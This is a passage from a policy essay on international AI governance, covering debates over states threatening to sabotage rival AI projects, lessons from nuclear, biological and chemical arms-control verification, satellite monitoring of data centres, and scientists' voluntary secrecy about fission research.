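According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the clearest case for sabotage is a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without people. Developers are approaching that gradually. OpenAI's agents got much better at research tasks during 2026, but at no point could a rival have concluded from their success rate that it was time to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this the "salami slicing" problem, in which a developer can cross the line through steps that are each too small to start a war over.

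MIRI adds that the line is too close to the danger, because an intelligence explosion might be over before a rival could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between full automation and superintelligence. But the rival first has to recognise that full automation has begun. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could say only that the company's models had plausibly crossed its threshold for automated research. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

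Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that a vague threat can still work. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Laws also restrain people despite using vague words like "reasonable". If talks failed, mild early attacks could show a developer that it had gone too far. But a government knows whether it has ordered an attack on a power grid, while an AI company may not know how close it is to automating its research, so it could provoke an attack without having decided to take the risk.

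MIRI would rather apply the threat to activities that outsiders can monitor more easily, such as manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. This would make the threat clearer, but it would also forbid a lot of harmless work. States would probably want something in return, such as the mutual limits in the treaty that MIRI drafted later that year.

### Whether a rival could see enough

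*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, warns against relying too much on counts of chips and data centres. Such counts can miss a breakthrough, which could let the rival win. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost much less than leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms. Spies could also see China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was close to superintelligence, which could start a needless conflict.

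Dispersed work is harder to watch. At least a dozen American companies were developing advanced models in 2025, many of them at several sites, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers might later spread training over many places or hide their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and that most companies' security is lax. That was a fair answer in 2025, but it depends on security staying lax, and OpenAI has since tightened it around Astra.

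Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would also persuade rivals to admit inspectors. MIRI calls this circular, because a state may need inspectors to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead make a threat unrelated to dangerous AI, but its rival would have good reason to resist that as blackmail. A state could partly avoid the circularity by basing its first threats on what its spies can see and using them to seek more access, but it would be making those threats when it knew least.

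### Whether sabotage would do enough

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it, because developers can return to an earlier version of a model or repair the damage. Its essay mentions war games in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly and both continued more slowly. A few games are weak evidence about real governments, but *Against racing to AGI* also predicts a slowdown rather than a permanent halt. A slowdown could still be valuable if people used the time for safety research.

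Three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, raised a more basic problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well race. Suppose again that a state values racing alone at 4 and joint restraint at 3. Suppose also that it values a wrecked project at 2, and let p be the chance that sabotage succeeds. Racing is then worth 4 − 2p, which is less than 3 when p is more than a half, so a high enough chance of successful sabotage can deter the state. But if the state values a wrecked project at 3, the same as restraint, racing is worth 4 − p, which is never less than 3.

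Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would also have to spend money and effort on protecting its project, and would face harsher measures if it continued. Only these additional burdens can deter the state in the second calculation. If the state has the means to protect its project, the saboteur has to threaten something worse than the project's loss, which is why MIRI expects the policy to shift gradually towards attacks on other targets and a much greater risk of war.

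### The risk of war

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple formula to explain why nuclear powers rarely gain by striking first. Let I be the cost of the attack, D the damage from retaliation, and π the chance that the attack disarms the enemy. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 90% chance of disarming the enemy is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than about 12. If the chance is 10%, the prize must be worth more than 910. Countries therefore hide some of their missiles to keep that chance low. The paper argues that nothing similar restrains a race to AGI, because the loser would be too weak to retaliate against the winner.

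A country that sabotages a rival's data centres is in a worse position than one that wins the AI race, because the rival still has its missiles. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

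Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war over an activity that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if the rival's AI was evidently going through an intelligence explosion, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. If they are right, the threat becomes believable only when little time is left to carry it out. The state leading in AI might also be tempted to attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI as well as to deny them to rivals.

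Mazarr and two RAND colleagues predicted that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself causes this danger, and that agreed steps and regular talks would make a hasty attack less likely. They have a point, because frightened governments might turn to sabotage even if nobody had proposed it. But governments could hold talks and agree on steps without declaring a policy of sabotage, and declaring one would make each side prepare for an attack.

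### The pull towards secrecy

A developer that expects sabotage has an obvious reason to hide, but Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep their AI projects vulnerable. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney adds in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that a government that favoured MAIM might choose not to give its developers the strongest available security, so that rivals could see what they were doing. This is hard to reconcile with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because security that a foreign government can get through may also let others in.

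A government could also reject MAIM, protect and conceal its projects, and threaten massive retaliation against any saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be if states had no clear agreement on what would provoke an attack. As more states protect their projects this way, saboteurs have fewer mild options. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects could withstand everything short of missiles, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable.

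Two proposals from RAND would have the United States withstand attacks rather than threaten them. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could seize control. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, while each makes its own harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and say their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of AI progress. These plans might well reduce the risk of war, but they would leave a reckless developer free to continue.

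### How likely the threat is to work

Delaney has put rough numbers on the argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

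Halving any one of Delaney's guesses halves his estimate. The estimate also describes attacks better than threats, because his second condition requires an attack, while a threat that worked perfectly would stop the United States without one. Still, a one-in-four chance of a delay that might last only six months is a poor basis for safety, particularly if the other outcomes include a war between nuclear powers.

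### Why only states can make this threat

States have armed forces, and some have nuclear weapons to discourage retaliation. They can also offer to slow their own AI projects in return, as China could if the United States did the same, while a campaign group usually has no AI project to give up. The legal case for sabotage is doubtful even for states. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model hardly looks like one, though Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war.

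A private group that sabotaged a developer would be committing a crime. One writer raised the idea of violence against AI researchers in an early online post, but withdrew it after readers rejected it as wrong and self-defeating. The writer decided it would be better to track AGI projects and lobby to have dangerous ones defunded.

A private group can lawfully threaten a developer only with bad publicity, lawsuits, and the loss of funding or staff. Bad publicity can hurt a company that sells to the public but has little effect on a secret state project. A lawsuit must show that the developer broke a legal duty, and the new American laws do not forbid a company to automate its research. If investors withdraw, others may replace them. Skilled researchers are harder to replace, so a large group of them threatening to leave together might have the most influence.

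If states adopted a policy of sabotage, it would make an envoy's work harder. The envoy could usefully warn a developer about what other governments would not tolerate, but the developer would probably refuse the visit if it feared that the envoy's notes might help a foreign government choose targets.

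## Whether outsiders can detect dangerous work

Treaty inspectors and states that threaten sabotage need to know what developers are doing, and even an envoy needs to know whom to visit. Nobody has yet had to look for a hidden intelligence explosion, but governments have spent decades looking for hidden weapons programmes and have missed some very large ones.

### How nuclear safeguards work

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons must declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let inspectors check it. These checks, which the agency calls safeguards, resemble an audit. Inspectors start with the amount of material a plant had at the beginning of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. A plant that began the year with 500 kg of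 plutonium, received 200 kg and shipped 190 kg should have 510 kg. If inspectors find 507 kg, either the measurements were off or somebody has taken 3 kg.

Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container and cameras record what happens around it, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again. They also check that the plant matches its declared design and take environmental samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work.

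How closely they look depends largely on two numbers. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses along the way. The conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had already built and tested everything else. The IAEA gives these values in its safeguards glossary:

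| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors try to detect a loss of nuclear material within roughly its conversion time, which is the time needed to turn it into bomb components. Plutonium metal therefore needs much closer watching than fresh reactor fuel.

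The numbers also reflect what member states will pay for. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. Measurement error is another limit. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be off by 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities.

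The accounting used for nuclear material would work less well for AI. Stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall in the inventory, but a thief can copy a model without removing the original. Inspectors could count chips as they count fuel rods, but they would also have to know what the chips had been used for, because a banned training run doesn't change the number of chips.

The IAEA also has the least oversight in the United States and China, the countries that matter most for AI. They are among the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, and the agency checks only selected facilities in those five. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the agency's finding that material in those facilities had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow. Other countries can withdraw material from safeguards for permitted military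 uses such as submarine reactors. If an AI treaty had a similar exception for military computing, a government could do its most dangerous work under that exception.

### What random inspection can find

Suppose a country declares 100 data centres, one of which is breaking the rules, and inspectors visit 20 chosen at random in each round. They have a 20% chance of visiting the violating site in any one round. The chance that they miss it five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so they have about a 67% chance of finding it within five rounds. This assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation at a site they visit. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance falls to about 41%.

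It is better to keep every site in the draw each round, even though inspectors could visit all 100 sites in five rounds by never returning to one they had seen. If they never returned, each operator would know after a visit that nobody was coming back for a while. With every site in the draw, inspectors have only a 36% chance of visiting a site during a violation that lasts two rounds.

More rounds of inspection will not find a site that is missing from the list of declared sites. If half of all violators used undeclared sites, five rounds would catch only about a third of all violators.

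### Iraq's hidden programme

Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre twice a year and checked buildings that occupied little more than a quarter of the site. In November 1991 a British minister, Douglas Hogg, told Parliament that the agency's reports had shown no significant diversion of the material under safeguards (Hansard, 1991). The records of that material were probably mostly accurate, but Iraq had carried out most of its weapons programme with uranium that was never included in them.

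Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, describes how inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear work. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare all such work and sent inspectors to check. Iraq at first denied having any material usable for weapons. The first team, in May 1991, found bombed buildings that had been stripped of equipment. At another site, Tarmiya, the Iraqis said they had been making transformers, but the inspectors noticed a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit that explanation.

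Soon afterwards, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Experts who had worked on the American bomb project in the 1940s studied the pictures of Tarmiya and identified the site's purpose. Inspectors had been looking for centrifuges, but the discs were magnets for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by a method the United States had abandoned long before.

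The second team tracked the discs to a military camp but could not get in for three days, and by then the discs were gone. The team then arrived at another camp without warning. While guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after the convoy and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment. In July, under pressure from the Security Council, Iraq handed over a list that included nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported.

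The electricity supply at Tarmiya revealed Iraq's enrichment programme only to inspectors who were already inside the site, and they still needed help from retired calutron experts. They also had foreign intelligence and a Security Council mandate, which ordinary inspectors had lacked. The case therefore offers only limited encouragement to anyone who hopes to find hidden data centres by their heavy power use.

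The IAEA responded by asking whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. This work led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, under which a state reports on more of its nuclear activities, including uranium mines, and opens more places to inspectors. But states can choose whether to adopt it, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* notes. A state with something to hide can stay out, though this makes it look suspicious.

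American intelligence later made the opposite mistake about Iraq, concluding in 2002 that it was continuing banned programmes it had in fact suspended by 1996. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq had previously hidden its work so well that a lack of evidence seemed normal. An AI developer that hid one dangerous project might likewise struggle to convince anyone that it had stopped.

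### A treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing the treaty, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug maker, as cover for what became the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

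In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at the laboratory, but for years some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Researchers settled the question only after they visited in 1992 and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was mainly from insiders, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes and defected to Britain in 1989.

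Hibbard argued in 2003 that a secret AI project in an open society would probably be exposed. The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that this depends heavily on the society being open, because tens of thousands of people in a closed one kept the programme secret for about fifteen years. The work was also easier to disguise because vaccine and weapons factories can use the same equipment, just as commercial data centres and dangerous AI projects can use the same chips.

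Negotiators spent years on a plan to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheating and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories.

### Counting missiles and watching chemical plants

The New START treaty shows how thorough inspection can be. It took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two countries told each other where their missiles and bombers were, and sent inspectors to check. At a base, inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. The host could cover the warheads, so inspectors learned how many there were but not how they were built. Over ten years, the two countries carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to buzb.uz's *New START expires*.

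Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the United States then stopped sharing its own data. Without inspectors, American officials could say only that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* records that Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but apparently gave no formal answer.

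New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations on new limits that month, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the United States and Russia had agreed to keep talking.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers almost every country. Its inspectors visit civilian chemical plants and watch members destroy their declared weapons. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host may cover sensitive equipment but may not refuse the inspection. In principle this covers undeclared sites, but no member used it in the treaty's first quarter-century. A government that demands an inspection risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and it may have to reveal how it came to suspect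 the site.

In September 2017 the convention's inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent that Russia had developed but not declared. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The inspectors had correctly verified what Russia declared, as the IAEA had done in Iraq.

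New START's inspectors counted a limited number of large objects, such as missiles, in two countries. Chemical weapons are harder to detect because a small plant almost anywhere can make them. The biggest AI data centres are, like missiles, easier to detect than small clusters of chips or the ideas that make training cheaper.

### Why states refuse to let inspectors in

A state could prove that it was not cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman think states rarely do so because the inspectors would also learn how to attack them.

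Their model gives two conditions for an agreement. One is that monitoring must be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitors notice an effort that has not yet succeeded. Let S be the benefit the agreement brings, which a cheat would lose on discovery, G what a successful cheat would gain, and k the cost of the effort. Leaving out the discount for future benefits, the agreement can hold only if

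(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the chance that the cheating is exposed, by success or by detection, multiplied by what the cheat would lose. The right side is the expected gain. If S is 5, G is 20, k is 0.5 and λ is 20%, monitors need at least a 62.5% chance of noticing the cheating. If only λ changes, rising to 25%, they need about 87%. A small increase in how fast a cheat can succeed therefore requires much better monitoring, which is a problem for AI if self-improvement makes progress very fast.

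The other condition limits openness. If inspections reveal so many weaknesses that the inspecting side would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement, the other side will not allow them. When one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely permit, no agreement is possible, even if both would like one.

The two researchers test this on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could see them. They failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors' visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that hid its weapons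 programmes, but that office also guarded Saddam himself. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams.

In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty succeeded with a narrower plan. At one factory, a sensor checked whether each missile leaving the gate was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

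The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the explanation covers a lot of history, but it is probably incomplete. An analysis of arms agreements by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University concludes that they depend most on whether anyone at home will make sacrifices to keep them. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic critics are so hard to satisfy because the inspections those critics want would expose too much. That fits the failed negotiations better than New START. Russia had accepted inspections under that treaty for years before the pandemic stopped them, and it suspended its participation only during the war in Ukraine.

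AI makes the dilemma worse in one way, because an inspector who can examine a developer's training code or copy its model may obtain the capability that the treaty was meant to control. Seeing a missile base teaches an inspector how to attack it, but does not provide a missile. However, most large data centres belong to companies and are outside military bases, so a visit to one need not expose much about a country's armed forces.

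*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that whether states can reach an agreement depends on how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology, and on how widely both the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. AI is a hard case because its military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and both sectors use it widely. Coe and Vaynman mention the drastic remedy of banning the civilian use as well. The powers of the 1920s, for example, could have stopped making motor vehicles altogether, so that nobody would have needed to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory. MIRI's draft treaty applies a milder form of this idea to AI by capping nearly all large training runs, including useful ones.

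### Who holds the power to inspect

The Alva Myrdal Centre keeps a database of 128 arms control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into four groups: those where an independent body checks compliance, those where states report on themselves, those where members can only consult one another, and those with no oversight. Nearly 40% have no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

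Tefera and colleagues conclude that such agreements need mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. The timing is consistent with this, since the 1990s followed the Cold War, but many other things changed then. In Coe and Vaynman's model, good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary.

Countries that sign an agreement usually do the inspecting themselves. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements among more than two countries, they did so in just over half, and international bodies handled the rest. These bodies were responsible for 9 of the 13 mechanisms that allow challenge inspections. The MIRI draft follows the two-country pattern, with American and Chinese inspectors in the same building.

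Another team, at an AI safety hackathon, coded all 128 agreements for who may inspect, who has to report and comply, and who may contest a finding. Agreements with stronger inspection powers also tended to impose heavier compliance burdens, but rights to contest a finding did not increase as much. Agreements with many members gave them more chances to consult but weaker inspection powers than two-country agreements did. If AI agreements followed the same pattern, most countries would take part in the meetings, but the few that own the chips would decide what counted as a violation.

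Such coding covers only the text of a treaty, so it cannot show whether anyone used a power or whom a burden fell on. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty looks mild in the hackathon team's data, although it subjects most countries to inspections that the five nuclear powers largely avoid. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) had a similar difficulty in *Trust but Quantify*, which gives 31 agreements a score out of 100 for the strength of their verification. New START got about 57, and the Biological Weapons Convention got about 19, which seems generous for a treaty without inspectors. The scores also depend on weights that the researchers chose, though readers can change them.

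### What outsiders can see of AI

Some of the earliest monitoring of AGI developers used only public information. In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, searched publications, conference proceedings and websites for groups trying to build AGI. He found 45 projects, most of them in universities or companies and nearly all in the United States or its allies. DeepMind and OpenAI were among the largest. A 2020 update by Baum and two colleagues found 72, though some of the increase may have come from better searching rather than growth in the field.

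An envoy could have used these surveys as a list of people to visit, with notes on each project's goals and attention to safety. But the surveys covered only projects that described themselves as AGI research and published something about it, so they would have missed a secret state programme or a company that called its work something else. The number of projects was also a poor measure of danger, since a few people writing code in a university counted as one project, just as DeepMind did.

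Outsiders can also learn from what researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. This approach works poorly for AI because companies now routinely keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons. Job advertisements may reveal more, since a developer that wants hundreds of chip engineers or specialists in automated research has to let them know somehow. But advertisements show only what a company hopes to do.

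Data centres are much easier to see. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a site that Huawei has been building in Inner Mongolia since October 2023. The analysts combined satellite pictures with company statements and local government notices. They estimated power use from the cooling equipment and found that only two of the site's three zones had enough cooling for AI work. To decide when a building had started running, they looked for coloured streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images, water vapour over the cooling towers, and cars parked in front.

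Epoch AI measures the site's capacity in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this unit compares a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure the site grew from about 19,000 in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* put the site at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

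The analysts learned an impressive amount about a Chinese company's buildings without its help. This might reassure a government that feared a sudden Chinese lead, although one known site does not reveal China's total computing capacity. The estimate also depends on assumptions about what is inside. Satellites cannot identify the chips, so the analysts inferred them from what Huawei had available. They assumed that the racks were 76% full, the reported average for the area. If every rack were full, the buildings would hold the equivalent of about 107,000 H100s. Huawei was also not hiding the site, and a secret project would not file a completion notice with the local government.

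### What they cannot see

The Horinger pictures show how much computing the site could do, but not what it is doing. If each H100-equivalent sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 81,000 of them working together would take about 36 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the point at which California's law begins to apply. They would take less than nine hours to perform 10²⁴, the most that MIRI's draft would allow anyone. Epoch AI's entry lists seven high-resolution images of the site. A satellite that passes overhead every few weeks would probably miss a nine-hour training run, and from above such a run might look the same as heavy chatbot use.

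Power meters would help, but they too can miss important changes. When OpenAI shifted chip use from Astra-class models to others in August 2026, an outsider watching the company's electricity use would have noticed little difference. The public knows about the shift because OpenAI disclosed it.

Better algorithms are even harder to observe, since an idea that halves the computing needed for training may be a few lines of code in one person's notebook. Outsiders also cannot see how far a company has handed its research over to AI, because agents designing the next model use the same chips as agents answering customers' questions. The extent of this automation is probably the most important fact about a developer for forecasting an intelligence explosion, and it is one of the hardest to learn without the developer's help.

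People inside an organisation know about work that outsiders may miss. Insiders revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and in 1995 the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law led inspectors to much of what Iraq was still hiding. But these insiders came forward years after the work began, and nobody could have counted on them to do so. If AI agents do more of the research, fewer people will be in a position to notice something wrong and report it.

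### Checking without learning secrets

Coe and Vaynman suggest ways to ease the conflict between openness and security. Better sensors let a state watch from outside, as satellites did for the missile agreements of the 1970s. A neutral inspector trusted by both sides could report whether each was complying and reveal nothing else. Much of the recent research on AI is an attempt to build a machine that could serve as this inspector, as Shulman suggested.

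The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on large data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would install simple devices in the data centres solely to help with verification. They would also build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where computers could analyse sensitive records without anyone seeing them. The sensor at the missile factory gate worked on a similar principle. The researchers are less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where detailed rules face severe political obstacles.

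Researchers have proposed six largely independent kinds of check, including security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers, so no single one has to catch every violation. If each had a 30% chance of detecting a violation, and their failures were independent, at least one would detect it about 88% of the time. In practice the failures might be linked, because a government determined to hide something would pressure its engineers and its whistleblowers at the same time.

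Most of this equipment still has to be built. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, where about 40 people from companies, universities and non-profits spent several days deciding what to build first. That is a small group for a task that may have to satisfy two rival superpowers. MIRI's draft treaty allows 120 days to bring large chip clusters into monitored facilities, so much of the equipment would have to exist before anyone signed.

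One piece of the technology has already worked on a real product, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of the model by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Google did not want to hand over the model, and AVERI did not want Google to see its safety questions in advance. The model and the questions therefore went in encrypted form into a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, whose hardware proved to each side that it was running only the code they had approved. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

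Two rival governments would need more than this, since the enclave belonged to Google and a foreign inspector might not trust the hardware. Google also chose which model to submit. Inspectors can use an enclave to test how the submitted model answers questions, but they would need some other way to learn whether a developer was running a more powerful one elsewhere.

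## Whether scientists hold back when asked

An envoy who finds dangerous work still has to persuade someone to stop it. Since 1939, scientists and governments have asked researchers to keep quiet about nuclear fission, postpone experiments on genes and viruses, show cryptography papers to an intelligence agency, and stay out of hostile states' weapons programmes. They often had little power over the people they asked.

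### Fission in 1939 and 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results privately instead of publishing them. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and the secrecy alien to science. They also suspected Szilard of wanting money, because he had patented his ideas.

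At the end of 1938, scientists in Germany split the uranium atom. If each splitting atom released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms, and a bomb might be possible. When Szilard, by then in New York, took this worry to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions. On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French work, to suggest that physicists might have to stop publishing.

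Szilard had no job and no authority, but he could offer to protect scientists' credit for their discoveries. Under his plan, journals would record the date they received a paper and print it later, while cooperating laboratories exchanged manuscripts. He also thought he had some leverage, because a laboratory that kept publishing would give away its results and get none in return.

He came close to succeeding. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with his colleagues, and Columbia asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. A group in Washington promised to cooperate, as did two prominent British physicists. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but was willing to try it. In early April Joliot-Curie cabled that he would publish, and Columbia released its papers after a delay of about three weeks.

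The French team refused because they believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed credit for their work to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone else would keep quiet, particularly after an American news service wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had already made their discovery. Reassurance might have removed that doubt, but Szilard was poorly placed to give it. He had promised a cable that did not arrive for weeks, and Fermi had written to Joliot-Curie two days after Szilard's letter without mentioning secrecy. Weart thinks the French would have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had proposed it.

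On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments within weeks, and both countries began official research.

A second attempt, in 1940, worked much better. Szilard held back one of his own papers and persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to delay another, which described the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner did not realise this. The US government would only suggest that the physicists censor themselves. That June two physicists at Berkeley published a closely related result, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors, asking them to send every paper on fission to a committee of physicists. He offered to have withheld papers published later, with their original dates and thanks to the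 authors for their public spirit. Szilard had also wanted to pay young physicists who withheld papers, since they had yet to make their names.

Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. It had no legal power, but German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Voluntary censorship lasted until the government's wartime secrecy replaced it. The *Physical Review* printed Turner's paper in 1946.

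The censorship may have had a large effect. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and Columbia asked him not to publish. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on it and never obtained enough heavy water, the rare alternative. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Szilard probably slowed the German project, but this may not have mattered because the project was far behind for other reasons.

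The physicists withheld papers but continued the research. Szilard himself had helped alert President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. The physicists' secrecy kept information from an enemy while their own side built the weapon, so it is a poor precedent for persuading every developer to wait. AI companies already do something similar when they keep their best methods to themselves.

### Rotblat's resignation and the Pugwash conferences

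*Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* gives the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the American atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up, he left without being asked. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his example could not influence them at the time.

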